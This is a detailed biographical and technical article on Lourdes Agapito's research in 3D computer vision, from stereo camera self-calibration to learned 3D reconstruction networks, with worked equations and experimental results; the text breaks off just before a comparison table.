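# Lourdes Agapito: a career in 3D computer vision and synthetic video

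## Doctorate in Madrid and research at Oxford on stereo vision and camera calibration

Lourdes Agapito is Professor of 3D Vision at University College London (UCL), where she works in computer vision, the study of how computers extract information from images and video. In 2017 she co-founded Synthesia, a London company that makes AI-generated video of people speaking. According to the Prairie Institute's short biography, *DE AGAPITO VICENTE Lourdes*, she has spent her research career getting 3D information out of single images and videos. Her early papers, published under the surname de Agapito, deal with the geometry this requires.

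### Depth from two cameras

A photograph records the direction of each thing in view but not its distance. Light from a point in the scene travels straight through the centre of the lens to one pixel, and light from any other point on that line would reach the same pixel. So a small ball close to the camera and a large one far away can look identical. This flattening of three dimensions into two is called projection.

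A second camera restores the missing distance. Place two identical cameras side by side, facing the same way, and a given point will appear at slightly different positions in the two images. The nearer the point, the larger the shift. Similar triangles give the relation

Z = fB/d

where Z is the depth of the point, f the focal length in pixels, B the separation between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. Take f = 800 pixels and B = 0.12 m. A shift of 16 pixels puts the point 6 m away, and a shift of 17 pixels puts it at about 5.65 m, so a matching mistake of one pixel moves the point by 35 cm. Close up, the same mistake hardly matters: shifts of 96 and 97 pixels correspond to 1 m and 99 cm. For small mistakes the error in depth grows roughly with the square of the distance.

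The formula also needs the right value of f, the focal length. If f is 10% too large, every computed depth is also 10% too large, so the point at 6 m appears to be at 6.6 m. Camera calibration means finding a camera's internal settings, such as focal length, so that a program can turn image positions into directions in space. The classical method is to photograph an object whose shape is exactly known, usually a grid or a chessboard. This works well in a laboratory but badly on a robot, because the settings change whenever the lens zooms. Self-calibration finds these settings from the images alone, without a known object. In *Self-Calibration of a Stereo Rig from Unknown Camera Motions and Point Correspondences*, Luong and Faugeras (1996) showed in theory and on real images that a stereo rig can be completely calibrated using points matched between images taken as it makes unknown movements.

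A single moving camera can also take the place of two, with its successive views serving as the stereo pair, but the distance and angle between those views are unknown. Structure from motion recovers both the 3D shape of the scene and the camera's movement from several such images. Luong and Faugeras (1997), in *Self Calibration of a moving camera from point correspondences and fundamental matrices*, found that point matches across three images are enough to calibrate the camera and reconstruct the scene "up to a similarity", meaning with the correct shape but an unknown overall size. These methods assume a rigid scene. If the object bends between views, both its bending and the camera's movement change the images, and the two effects are hard to separate. Agapito later worked on this problem at Queen Mary.

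### The Madrid thesis

Agapito came to computer vision through robotics. She told the story in *Lourdes Agapito On Synthetic Media*, a 2020 interview by LDV Capital, a venture fund that has invested in Synthesia. After her Master's degree, she went to a summer school where a research group presented a robot that used an ultrasound sensor to avoid obstacles. Fascinated, she began a PhD with the group in 1991. Her thesis explored how two cameras might gather the information needed to guide a robot. She said that what anyone could do at the time "was pretty limited".

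She did not name the group. The best evidence is a conference paper from the end of her doctorate, *Direct methods for self-calibration of a moving stereo head* (Brooks, de Agapito and colleagues, 1996), which gives her address as the Instituto de Automática Industrial in La Poveda, near Madrid. The institute, which belonged to Spain's national research council, CSIC, very probably hosted her doctoral research, though an author's address does not prove it. Her degree came from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, where María Teresa de Pedro Lucio supervised the thesis.

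Her BSc and MSc are also from the Complutense, according to the speaker biography for *Perceiving the 3D World from Images and Video* (2021), her invited talk at a machine-learning conference. Neither that biography nor the Prairie Institute's gives a subject for any of her degrees, but Agapito told LDV Capital that her Master's was in computer science. The subject of her first degree is unclear.

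The Spanish title of the 1996 thesis translates as "Hierarchical matching strategies and direct self-calibration methods for a binocular stereoscopic system". Matching is used to find the shift d and self-calibration to find the focal length f, the two quantities in the depth formula that a robot has to find for itself.

Matching means finding each feature of the left image in the right one. Many features look alike, and a wrong pairing produces a wrong depth. A hierarchical strategy matches the large or distinctive structures first and uses them to narrow the search for the rest. If a window frame has shifted by 16 pixels between the two images, the program only needs to look for the window's handle at shifts close to 16. Another Madrid group, Maravall Gomez Allende and Fernandez Lopez, built a system of this general kind. They reduced each image to straight line segments, stored the orientation,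 length and average slope of each one, and matched the segments level by level.

The self-calibration half is easier to reconstruct, because Agapito published it with Michael Brooks and others. They used a stereo head, which has two cameras on a bar, each free to turn inwards. Matched points m and m′ in the left and right images satisfy the equation mᵀFm′ = 0, where F, the fundamental matrix, is a 3 × 3 table of numbers. This means that the match for a point in one image must lie on a particular line in the other. A program can estimate F from matched points without any information about the cameras, but the cameras' focal lengths and angles are combined in its entries. "Direct" methods separate them with explicit formulae, while other methods search for them by repeated adjustment.

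Suppose that both cameras have the same focal length, and that the principal point of each image (where the camera's line of sight meets it) is known. If δ₁ to δ₉ are the entries of the estimated matrix, read row by row, then

f = √((δ₈² − δ₆²) / (δ₄² − δ₂²))

and the two inward angles follow from f. The formula has a blind spot. When the cameras turn inwards by equal angles, the top and the bottom of the fraction both become zero and the focal length cannot be found. This is awkward, since equal angles are what a head adopts when it looks at something straight in front of it. Matters get worse if the focal lengths differ, because there are then five unknowns (one of them the scale of the matrix) and only four equations. Brooks and colleagues concluded that a stationary stereo head is a degenerate arrangement, one in which some of the usual power to self-calibrate is lost.

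To solve this, they moved the head and took a second pair of pictures. Each camera's images from before and after the move share one focal length, so the formula applies to them. Once both focal lengths are known, the angles between the left and right cameras can be calculated. The method requires that the head move in a plane, with some allowance for tilting up or down, and that each lens keep the same focal length throughout.

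The 1996 tests simulated 35 random points in front of a virtual head with lenses of 6 mm and 8 mm, set 300 mm apart. The researchers added random noise to the positions of the image points and ran the calibration 20 times at each noise level. At the highest level, a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels, the error in the right camera's focal length was 5.2%, and the estimated distances the cameras had travelled were off by up to 14%. Errors grew roughly in proportion to the noise, and they noted that automatic techniques could routinely locate points to better than half a pixel.

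A longer version, *Towards robust metric reconstruction via a dynamic uncalibrated stereo head* (Brooks, de Agapito and colleagues, 1998), added tests on real photographs. Agapito had an Oxford address by then. The group reconstructed a calibration grid from two views taken by one moving camera, using the grid only to check the result. The reconstruction had a 3% error in the sides of the grid's squares and a 2.2-degree error in the angle between its two boards. The group also photographed a cluttered office, deliberately using a poor-quality stereo head with 12 mm and 8 mm lenses. The ratio of the estimated focal lengths was 1.56, against a nominal 1.5, and desks, papers and a pillar kept their right angles in the reconstruction.

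The same paper cites the thesis on what happens when the head is not built quite as the equations assume. In simulation, with half a pixel of noise, mounting one camera up to 15 mm higher than the other caused an error of less than 1% in the focal length. Tilting one camera by up to 3 degrees caused an error of 1.2%, and the two faults together caused up to 3%. The pose of the cameras mattered far more than these construction faults. With the principal point misplaced by 5 pixels horizontally, the two angles had to differ by at least 5 degrees to keep the focal length within 10% of its true value. The good results above all come from poses that the researchers chose with this in mind, and a robot in ordinary use would not always adopt such poses.

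### Rotating and zooming cameras at Oxford

From 1997 to 1999, Agapito held a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union award for postdoctoral researchers, in the Robotics Research Group at the University of Oxford. She worked in the group's Active Vision Laboratory, where the cameras could turn and zoom under computer control. She collaborated mainly with Eric Hayman and Ian Reid.

In their 1998 conference paper *Self-Calibration of a Rotating Camera with Varying Intrinsic Parameters*, De Agapito, Hayman and Reid studied a camera that stays in one place but turns and changes its zoom. Television cameras at football grounds do this, as do many surveillance cameras and camcorders panned from a fixed spot. They pointed out that this case had been overlooked. Richard Hartley had already shown how to calibrate a rotating camera with fixed settings, and others had dealt with changing settings in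 a camera that also changes position.

A camera that only rotates cannot measure depth, because its baseline B is zero. This helps with calibration, because the way the image changes as the camera turns does not depend on how far away objects are. The camera's settings can therefore be estimated without knowing the scene.

The settings go into a 3 × 3 matrix K, with five numbers to find: the focal length measured in horizontal and in vertical pixel units, the two coordinates of the principal point, and the skew, which is zero when the rows and columns of pixels meet at right angles. Let X be the direction of a scene point. It appears in the first view at x₁ = K₁X. The camera then rotates by R and perhaps zooms, and the point appears at x₂ = K₂RX. Eliminating X gives x₂ = Hx₁, with

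H = K₂RK₁⁻¹

A program can compute the homography H from four or more matched points, up to an overall scale. K₁, K₂ and R are still unknown.

The next step gets rid of R. Rearranging gives R = K₂⁻¹HK₁, and any rotation matrix multiplied by its own transpose gives the identity matrix. It follows that

K₂K₂ᵀ = H(K₁K₁ᵀ)Hᵀ

which contains only the measured H and the camera settings. Both sides are symmetric matrices with six distinct entries. Since the overall scale is unknown, each new view supplies at most five equations. But K also has five unknowns, so if every setting could change in every view, each view would bring as many new unknowns as equations and the first view's settings would never be pinned down.

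Some of the camera's properties therefore have to be known in advance. Ordinary video cameras can reasonably be assumed to have zero skew and square pixels, which leaves three unknowns per view, the focal length and the two coordinates of the principal point. If all three may change, two views give only five equations for six unknowns, while three views give ten equations for nine. If only the focal length changes, two views can be enough.

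In 1998 the Oxford group solved the equations by iteration, starting from a guess and adjusting it until the two sides agreed as closely as possible. A year later, *Linear Self-Calibration of a Rotating and Zooming Camera* (de Agapito, Hayman and Hartley, 1999) replaced the search with a single linear calculation. It uses the inverse matrix, ω = (KKᵀ)⁻¹, which makes the algebra simple because each entry of ω₂ is a weighted sum of the entries of ω₁, with weights that come from H. Zero skew forces one entry of ω to be zero in every image, so each image gives one linear equation in the same five unknowns, and five images can be enough. Square pixels add a second equation per image, and a known principal point adds two more. Once ω₁ is known, a standard factorisation recovers K for each view, and R follows. The linear method is very fast, and it cannot get stuck on a wrong answer as an iterative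 search can.

To test the method on real pictures for the 1998 paper, the group filmed Wembley Stadium from the broadcast gantry with a camcorder on a tripod, panning and zooming out. The computed focal lengths and angles looked plausible, but there were no true values to compare them with. The better test was in the laboratory, where a motorised head swept a zoom camera round a circular path in front of a bookshelf. Encoders on the head recorded its angles to a hundredth of a degree, and a conventional calibration with an accurately machined grid supplied the true settings at each zoom position.

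When de Agapito and colleagues treated the principal point as unknown but fixed, the results matched the true values closely. When they let it vary from frame to frame, the method overestimated the focal length by 10%, although the angles remained accurate. In a sequence without zoom, letting it vary led to an underestimate. They suspected overfitting: the lens was a good one whose principal point barely moved, so the extra freedom went into fitting noise. In cheaper zoom lenses the principal point does move, which is why they had let it vary at Wembley. The user therefore still has to know something about the lens, and a wrong choice can cause an error as large as the 10% in the stereo example above.

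The group returned to depth when it considered more than one such camera. In *The Role of Self-Calibration in Euclidean Reconstruction*, Hayman, de Agapito and colleagues (2000) studied cameras at separate fixed points, each free to rotate and zoom, and asked what can reliably be recovered from them. Their comparison of several self-calibration methods on simulated and real data included a final bundle adjustment, which refines all the camera movements and 3D points together. Agapito, Hayman and Reid published the fullest account of the single-camera work in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in November 2001, according to the VisionBib bibliography's *Zoom Lens Calibration, Focal Lengths*.

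By then she had left Oxford, though the exact date is unclear from the published biographies. Some end her time there in 2000. The biography for Agapito's 2021 talk gives no end date and dates her appointment as a lecturer at Queen Mary University of London to 2001. These dates are compatible if she left at the end of 2000 or had a gap between the posts.

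## Queen Mary and the ERC grant for reconstructing deforming shapes from one camera

Agapito became a lecturer in computer science at Queen Mary University of London in 2001, a senior lecturer in 2007 and a reader, the rank below professor, in 2011. She moved to UCL in 2013. In a biography for the Spanish computer graphics conference CEIG (2019), she wrote that her early research dealt with static scenes but that her attention "soon turned" to objects that change shape. Her main subject at Queen Mary was non-rigid structure from motion, which means recovering the 3D shape of such an object along with the camera's movement.

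### The HUMANIS grant

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers in Europe, gave Agapito a Starting Grant under its 2007 call for her project HUMANIS (Human Motion Analysis from Image Sequences).

Agapito described the grant's aims in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. Commercial motion capture could already record a moving body or face, but it needed markers on the person and several calibrated cameras. She wanted to point one camera at someone for a few seconds and get a detailed 3D model automatically. She suggested that physiotherapists treating injured patients and animators could use the model, and that it might eventually guide a surgical robot. Earlier systems had treated the body as a skeleton of rigid parts, although muscles flex and clothes move. She planned to recover both the skeleton and the way each part deforms, without markers, prior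 models or examples.

The grant was worth €1,478,208 and ran from 1 November 2008 to 31 October 2014, according to *HUMANIS*, a third-party copy of the EU's project data. It lists Queen Mary as a beneficiary and UCL as coordinator and host institution, which fits a grant that moved with her in 2013. It shows a contribution of zero for both universities, so it is unclear how they divided the money. Her biographies for CEIG and for her 2021 talk mention no other ERC grant.

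### Too many unknowns

When an object deforms, a program has to separate changes of shape from movement. If the corner of a mouth shifts by 5 pixels between two frames, the person may have turned their head, smiled, or done both.

When a shape can change freely, a video from one camera provides fewer measurements than there are unknowns. If a program follows 50 points on a face through 100 frames, the two image coordinates of each point in each frame make 10,000 measurements. If the face were rigid, the unknowns would be 150 coordinates for its shape and three angles per frame for the camera's rotation, 450 in all. But a face that can change freely has a new shape in every frame, which makes 15,000 unknown coordinates, plus the camera's rotation angles.

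The 5,000 missing numbers are the depths. This is easiest to see with an orthographic camera, a simplified model in which all lines of sight are parallel. The model is a good approximation when the object is shallow compared with its distance from the camera. Each image then gives two of each point's three coordinates and no information about the third, so any set of depths fits the video perfectly, even if the camera's movement is known. More frames do not help, because each one adds 50 more unknown depths.

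### Shapes as mixtures

The way out is to assume that the object cannot take just any shape. Bregler, Hertzmann and Biermann (2000), in *Recovering Non-Rigid 3D Shape from Image Streams*, proposed that every shape in a video is a mixture of a few basic shapes. For a face, these might correspond roughly to a neutral expression, an open mouth and closed eyes. If B₁ to B_K are the basic shapes, the shape in frame t is

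Xₜ = lₜ₁B₁ + lₜ₂B₂ + … + lₜ_K B_K

where the weights l change from frame to frame but the basic shapes do not. The program has to find both from the video.

Let Rₜ be the first two rows of the camera's rotation matrix in frame t (an orthographic camera discards the third, which gives depth). With the origin at the centre of the points, their image positions are RₜXₜ. Stacking these positions for all frames gives a matrix W with two rows per frame and one column per point, and the mixture formula splits it into a product:

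W = MS

S contains the K basic shapes, one above another, so it has 3K rows. M has 3K columns, and its two rows for frame t are [lₜ₁Rₜ … lₜ_K Rₜ]. The product MS has rank at most 3K, meaning that at most 3K of its rows are independent. Tomasi and Kanade had already used the rigid case, where K = 1 and the rank is at most 3.

In the example, W has 200 rows and 50 columns, so its rank could be as high as 50. With K = 3, its rank is at most 9. The number of unknowns falls to about 1,050 (450 coordinates for the basic shapes, 300 weights and 300 rotation angles), while the number of measurements stays at 10,000.

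Bregler and colleagues tried the method on a 1,213-frame film from the early 1960s of a person talking, a 1,000-frame laboratory recording and 60 frames of a giraffe walking in a zoo. In the old film, one recovered shape pattern corresponded to the mouth opening and another to the eyes opening. With 16 basic shapes, the difference between the model's predictions and the tracked image points vanished. This is limited evidence that the 3D shapes were correct, because wrong depths can also fit the image and the team had no true 3D shapes to compare with. The method also needed every point to stay visible throughout. They could follow the giraffe's torso, neck and head, but not its legs.

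### Metric projections

Having enough equations does not make them easy to solve. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, splits W into two matrices of the right size, but the split is not unique. For any invertible matrix Q,

W = (MQ)(Q⁻¹S)

fits the images equally well. With K = 3, Q has 81 entries, and most choices give a distorted object. The right choice makes each frame's part of M consist of one genuine rotation, repeated K times with different weights. For a rigid object this requirement leads to linear equations. For a deforming one the equations are non-linear, and the direct solutions available in the 2000s coped badly with noise.

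Agapito's group first added assumptions. In 2006 Del Bue, Lladó and Agapito required some of the points on the object to be rigid. Three years later, with HUMANIS funding, the group found a way to enforce the rotation requirement itself. Paladini, Del Bue and colleagues, in *Factorization for Non-Rigid and Articulated Structure using Metric Projections*, started from a rigid reconstruction and then repeated three steps:

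1. Replace each frame's part of M with the closest matrix that has the required form.
2. Keep M fixed and find the S that best fits the images.
3. Keep S fixed and find the M that best fits them.

The first step is the "metric projection". After the third step, the K blocks for a frame usually imply different rotations, and the projection finds the single rotation and K weights that come closest to all of them. This is hard because the set of rotations is not convex, meaning that the average of two rotations is generally not a rotation. The researchers enlarged the set to a convex one, on which an efficient solver can find the best answer. In every experiment, that answer was a true rotation, so it was also the best answer to the original problem. This guarantees the best result for the projection, but the procedure as a whole can still produce a wrong shape.

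The same procedure also handles points that disappear from view, such as those on one cheek when the head turns. The program fills the gaps in W with a first guess, fits M and S, replaces the guesses with the corresponding values from the product MS, and repeats until the values stop changing.

Paladini and colleagues tested the method on two motion-capture recordings of faces, one from their own laboratory with 37 markers and 74 frames, and another with 40 markers and 106 frames. They projected the known 3D points onto a simulated image, added noise, deleted up to half of the data at random and reconstructed the faces with five basic shapes. With complete data, the new method did about as well as a leading rival by Torresani and colleagues. With data missing, it was clearly better in all but one case, where the two were comparable. It differed most from an earlier method from Agapito's own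 group, which adjusted all the unknowns together. With 30% of the data missing, the earlier method's error was 120% of the size of the shape, against 6% for the new method.

Deleting points at random is a fairly easy test, because when a real head turns, neighbouring points vanish together and stay hidden for many frames. The group also reconstructed 700 frames of a real conversation from 68 tracked points. The results looked good, but the group had no record of the true shape to measure them against.

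HUMANIS was also meant to recover the skeleton, and the 2009 paper covers objects with a hinge. Two rigid parts moving independently give W a rank of up to 6. A hinge gives them a shared axis and lowers the limit to 5, which lets a program locate the axis. On simulated boxes, the results were slightly better than those of a method by Philip Tresadern and Ian Reid, Agapito's former collaborator at Oxford. The 2009 method searched for the hinge axis by brute force. Paladini, Del Bue and colleagues extended the work in a 2011 Queen Mary report, *Optimal Metric Projections for Deformable and Articulated Structure-From-Motion*, which the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published in 2012. The journal version uses convex relaxation for the hinge problem too, and the relaxation was again exact in all the experiments.

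### Reconstructing every pixel

A few dozen points give only a rough outline of a face. Garg, Roussos and Agapito (2013), in *Dense Variational Reconstruction of Non-Rigid Surfaces from Monocular Video*, set out to find the depth of every pixel. They began by tracking each pixel of one reference frame through the rest of the video, using a method they had developed earlier. They then looked for the camera rotations and shapes that minimise

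E = λE_data + E_smooth + τE_rank

where λ and τ set the relative importance of the three terms.

E_data measures the fit to the image by adding up the squared distances between each pixel's tracked position and the position predicted from the estimated shape and rotation.

E_smooth favours surfaces on which neighbouring pixels have similar 3D positions. It uses total variation, which adds up the sizes of the changes between neighbours without squaring them. If the depth changes by 10 units across a row of pixels, the total is 10 whether the change comes in one jump or in ten steps of 1. If the changes were squared, the single jump would count as 100 and the ten steps as 10, so the method would blur real edges, such as the side of a nose.

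E_rank favours reconstructions that need few basic shapes. If each row of a matrix holds the whole shape from one frame, the rank of that matrix is the number of independent shapes. Rank is difficult to minimise directly, so the researchers used the trace norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly one independent pattern contributes, and minimising the sum pushes the weak ones to zero, so the user does not have to choose K in advance. Dai, Li and He (2012), in *A Simple Prior-free Method for Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion Factorization*, had already applied the trace norm to this problem, with low rank as their only assumption about the scene or the camera's movement. But their method still needed K to correct the distortion described above, and it did not include smoothness.

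The program alternates between improving the rotations and improving the shapes. Most of the work splits into small per-pixel calculations that a graphics processor can do in parallel. The program starts with a rigid reconstruction copied into every frame, so the object has to be mostly rigid, as a face is.

Garg and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic videos made from ten detailed 3D scans of facial expressions. They compared it with the group's metric projections method and with a "trajectory basis" method by Akhter and colleagues, which describes the path of each point over time as a mixture of smooth curves. For the other two methods, they reported the number of basic shapes that gave the lowest error. The table shows the average 3D error as a percentage of the size of the shape.

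| Synthetic video | Trajectory basis | Metric projections | Garg and colleagues | The same without E_rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 expressions, head turns through 60° | 18.38 | 19.44 | 4.01 | 4.13 |
| 10 expressions, head turns through 180° | 7.47 | 4.87 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| 99 frames, smooth changes of shape, less smooth rotation | 4.50 | 5.13 | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| 99 frames, shape and rotation both smooth | 6.61 | 5.81 | 2.81 | 3.89 |

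The new method was the most accurate on all four, and its advantage was greatest when the head turned least. The last column shows that removing the low-rank term hardly mattered in the first video. Ten unrelated expressions have almost no low-rank structure, so the large improvement must have come mainly from smoothness and the rigid starting point. In the longer videos, where each expression changes gradually into the next, the low-rank term made a real difference.

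These figures measure only the 3D step, since the researchers calculated the pixel tracks from the true shapes. Tracking is harder in real video. The researchers showed three real examples: a face in natural light, a person's back stretching and bending, and a heart beating during bypass surgery. The heart was the most difficult because it had moving highlights on its surface and rotated very little. The method still recovered its rhythm. Again, there were no true shapes for comparison.

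In CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, Agapito wrote that the main achievement of HUMANIS was turning an ordinary video camera into a 3D scanner for moving scenes. She also listed reconstructing complex scenes from YouTube videos and building models of whole object categories from image collections. The face and heart videos are demonstrations that support her main claim, but they do not show how accurate such a scanner would be.

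### When low rank fails

The main objection to all this work is that many objects do not have a small set of basic shapes. Low rank can handle a swinging door, which needs only three, with weights 1, cos θ and sin θ for an angle θ. But a crumpling cloth has many folds that move in different ways, and each adds more shapes. In the example with 50 points, the rank of W cannot exceed 50, so with 17 or more basic shapes the limit of 3K adds no constraint.

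In *Scalable Dense Non-rigid Structure-from-Motion*, Kumar, Cherian and colleagues (2018) made this objection specifically to the 2013 method. They argued that a single low-rank model for the whole surface misses how different parts deform. Their method divided the surface and the video into groups, gave each group its own low-rank model and estimated the grouping and the shapes together. They reported errors 1–2% lower than those of earlier methods on the standard tests. In a longer account, *Dense Non-Rigid Structure from Motion*, Kumar, Van Gool and colleagues (2020) called the 2013 method one of the first practical ways to reconstruct a dense surface without a template. They praised its performance but considered that it required too much computation.

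Agapito's group knew about the problem well before this. In 2011, Russell, Fayad and Agapito had modelled a deforming surface as a network of overlapping patches, each with its own simple model. Such patches can follow stronger deformations, but a further step has to join them into one surface. By 2015, after Agapito's move to UCL, the group was also tackling the dependence on pixel tracks. Its new method matched pixels and estimated the shape at the same time, but needed a 3D template of the object first.

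Other researchers replaced the low-rank assumption with physical ones. One is isometry, where distances along the surface stay the same. It suits paper, which bends but hardly stretches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Non-Rigid Structure-from-Motion via Differential Geometry with Recoverable Conformal Scale* that physical methods generally do better than low-rank ones on highly deformable objects. Their method assumes only that angles stay the same, so a patch of surface may also grow or shrink, as on a balloon. They reported better results than earlier methods, especially for strong bending. They noted that the problem has no solution without some assumption about how the object deforms.

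Low-rank methods are still in use. Kumar (2026), in *No Cones, No Duals*, presented a much faster low-rank method and tested it on the four synthetic face videos from 2013, each with 28,887 points. The new method took 8 to 15 seconds per video, while another recent method took about three hours. In Kumar's comparison, the 2013 method was more accurate than the new one on three of the four videos, with errors of 3.5% to 5.3% (higher than in the original paper). The 2018 method with local models was more accurate than both on all four. Kumar's method still needs reliable tracks and assumes an orthographic camera.

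In much of the recent work, researchers train a neural network on many examples so that it can predict the moving 3D scene directly, without solving a new set of equations for each video. *GUSH3R* (2026) contrasts the speed of this approach with the computation needed to optimise every scene separately. *Mesh4D* (2026) produces a complete deforming surface from one video in a single pass. The problem still requires an assumption, but it now comes from the training examples.

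Several of the networks recover the depth in each frame but cannot follow points as they move without a separate tracker, according to *V-DPM* (2026), which traces the subject back to Bregler and colleagues. *Learning Global Motion with Compact Gaussians for Feed-Forward 4D Reconstruction* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) still describes reconstructing a moving scene from one camera as a fundamental challenge. Many networks build the scene from small blurred blobs called Gaussians, creating a new set from the pixels of each frame. The same piece of surface then appears several times, which makes it harder for the network to learn how the scene moves.

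## Professorship at UCL, learned 3D models and honours

Agapito joined UCL's Department of Computer Science in 2013 and became a full professor in 2015. According to the biography for her 2021 talk, she heads the department's Vision and Imaging Science Group, is a founding member of UCL's AI Centre and co-directs its Centre for Doctoral Training in Foundational AI.

The AI Centre covers machine vision, machine learning and language processing, among other fields, according to CEME's *UCL Centre for Artificial Intelligence*. The doctoral centre within it trains researchers to improve the core algorithms of AI, according to FindAPhD's *Foundational Artificial Intelligence*. A £100 million programme funds the doctoral centre. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, began the programme in 2018 to train about 1,000 students at 14 universities. David Barber leads the UCL centre, according to UKRI's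 *How we work in artificial intelligence*.

Agapito was still in the department in November 2025, when *AMB3R* (Wang and Agapito, 2025) listed it as both authors' address. According to her Prairie Institute biography, which dates from 2023 or later, she also leads the Vision and Imaging Science Group. The biography mentions neither centre, so it is unclear whether she still co-directs the doctoral programme.

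### From written assumptions to learned ones

A shape prior is an assumption, built in or learned, about which 3D shapes are likely. At Queen Mary, Agapito's group mostly wrote its priors by hand. Priors such as low rank and smoothness apply equally well to a face and a beating heart but contain no information about what either looks like.

The alternative is to collect many 3D examples and fit a model to them. The simplest version keeps the mixture formula from the earlier work:

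X = μ + a₁B₁ + … + a_K B_K

Here μ is the average shape, and the basic shapes B₁ to B_K describe the main ways the examples differ from it. The program now has the basic shapes from the start, so only the weights and the camera's rotation are unknown.

Learned basic shapes can make a single image enough to estimate a person's 3D pose. A skeleton with 17 joints has 51 coordinates, but one image provides only 34 numbers. With ten basic shapes, the unknowns are ten weights and three rotation angles, plus the person's size and position in the picture.

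The examples also show how much each weight normally varies. If σₖ is the standard deviation of weight k, the program can minimise

E = E_image + Σ(aₖ/σₖ)²

where E_image measures the mismatch with the picture. A weight at its usual size adds 1 to the total and a weight three times as large adds 9, so the program accepts an unusual shape only if the image strongly supports it. The drawback is a bias towards the training examples. If they show only people standing up, the reconstruction of a gymnast will probably be wrong.

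### A person's pose from one image

Suppose a forearm is 25 cm long but looks 20 cm long to an orthographic camera. Its two ends must differ in depth by √(25² − 20²) = 15 cm, but the image does not show whether the hand is in front of the elbow or behind it. Twelve limb segments with the same ambiguity allow 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. A learned model of poses can rule out the many combinations that no human body could adopt.

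In *Lifting from the Deep* (2017), Denis Tome, Chris Russell and Agapito built such a model into a neural network. A common approach at the time was to locate the joints in the image and then estimate their depths, which meant that a misplaced joint spoiled everything that followed. Tome and colleagues alternated between the two tasks, so that the 3D estimate could correct the 2D one. Each stage of their network has four steps:

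1. Produce a "belief map" for each joint, a grid showing how likely the joint is to be at each position in the image.
2. Take the most likely positions and find the 3D pose that fits them best under the learned model.
3. Project that pose back into the image, which gives a second set of maps.
4. Blend the two sets and pass the result to the next stage.

For example, if the first step labels the arm of a chair as a wrist, the second may find no plausible body pose with a wrist there. The projected wrist then lands somewhere else, which gives the next stage another location to search.

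The researchers learned the pose model from motion-capture recordings. Sitting and walking are too different to share one average pose and one set of basic shapes, so they divided the poses into groups and built a separate model for each. The program tries a range of body rotations, uses a linear calculation to find the best weights for each, and keeps the best result. The pose model needs no photographs, and the joint detector needs only photographs with 2D labels, which is useful because very few ordinary photographs come with true 3D poses.

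They tested the method on Human3.6M, a large collection of laboratory recordings of actors performing everyday actions. The average error was 88.4 mm per joint, lower than that of earlier methods. It ranged from 65 mm for people giving directions to 174 mm for people sitting down, when limbs often hide one another. Later that year Julieta Martinez and colleagues reduced the average to 62.9 mm with a simple network that converted 2D joint positions directly into 3D ones. The network learned the regularities of human poses from matched 2D and 3D examples, without a separate pose model.

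### Furniture from video

*FroDO* (2020) applied a learned prior to whole objects. Agapito told LDV Capital that it was a collaboration between her group, Facebook Reality Labs and the University of Adelaide. Ian Reid, who had worked with her at Oxford, was a co-author.

Mixtures suit bodies, whose joints correspond from one person to the next. Chairs are harder, because half an office chair plus half a four-legged one is not a chair. FroDO describes each object by a shape code z, a short list of numbers, which a neural network turns into a surface:

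s = f(z, p)

For any point p in space, the network gives the distance s to the object's surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside. The surface is the set of points where s = 0. Training on many 3D models from one category, such as chairs, adjusts the network and the codes together until each code reproduces its object. Nearby codes then tend to give similar chairs.

The input is a video of a room with known camera positions. The program detects objects in each frame and combines the detections across frames to place a 3D box around each object. A second network estimates an initial shape code for each object from the images. The program then adjusts the code and the object's position until the reconstruction matches the video in outline, colour and the location of matched points. It starts with a sparse set of surface points, which is quick, and finishes with the full surface.

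The team tested FroDO on single photographs, videos of individual objects and scans of rooms with several pieces of furniture. Agapito said the result is a map of the room with each chair and table in its correct place, orientation and shape. Because every object is separate, a designer can move the furniture and produce new pictures of the room. If the camera never saw the back of a chair, FroDO fills it in from the prior, so it will look like part of a chair but may not match the real one. The method can only reconstruct objects from categories for which it has training examples.

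### Learning from whole scenes

Most of the group's recent work on static scenes builds on DUSt3R, a 2024 network that needs neither object categories nor calibrated cameras. From two photographs, it predicts a pointmap for each, which gives the 3D position of every pixel in the coordinates of the first camera. The camera's settings can also be calculated from a pointmap. For example, if a point 1 m to the side and 4 m away appears 200 pixels from the centre of the image, the focal length must be 200 × 4/1 = 800 pixels. A single prediction therefore supplies both the matches and the calibration that Agapito set out to find in her Madrid thesis.

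DUSt3R takes only two images at a time. With Hengyi Wang, a student at the doctoral centre, Agapito developed Spann3R, which adds images one by one. The network stores features from earlier images in a memory and uses them to place each new image in the same coordinate system. *Unravel* (2026), a paper on reconstructing scenes from single images, lists Spann3R among DUSt3R's successors as a method for streaming reconstruction.

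DUSt3R also cannot use information the user already has, such as a known focal length. *Pow3R* (Jang, Weinzaepfel and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Agapito and Naver Labs Europe, solved this by giving the network a random selection of extra information at each training step, so that it can accept any combination of camera settings, relative camera positions and partial depth measurements, or none.

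The latest of these papers, *AMB3R*, was a highlight paper at CVPR 2026. Wang and Agapito started from a weakness in the pointmap. If ten photographs show the same corner of a table, the network predicts ten positions for it, one per image, and nothing forces these positions to match. Older methods avoided this by storing the scene in 3D, where each location exists only once.

Their solution adds a 3D stage to VGGT, an existing network that processes many images together:

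1. VGGT predicts a position and a set of features for every pixel.
2. The program divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and averages the features of all the pixels that fall into the same one.
3. It strings the occupied voxels into a sequence, along a curve that keeps neighbours close together, and a second network processes the sequence.
4. Each pixel receives the updated features of the voxels nearest to it, and VGGT's final layers use them to make a better prediction.

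VGGT stays frozen, and the connections in the fourth step start at zero, so the combined system behaves exactly like the original when training begins. Training failed without this precaution. Training the new parts took about 80 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, which makes the work feasible for a university group.

Another component estimates real size, which can't be determined from the geometry alone. For each image, AMB3R predicts the distance in metres to one pixel of medium depth. If that pixel is 1.5 units away in the reconstruction and the predicted distance is 3 m, the scale is 2 m per unit. AMB3R then uses the median scale across all the images. This works because the training data contain many objects of familiar size.

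The table compares the depth estimates Wang and Agapito reported on five standard image collections, after correcting for overall scale. COLMAP is a widely used program that matches points and solves the geometry without a learned prior. π³ is another recent network.

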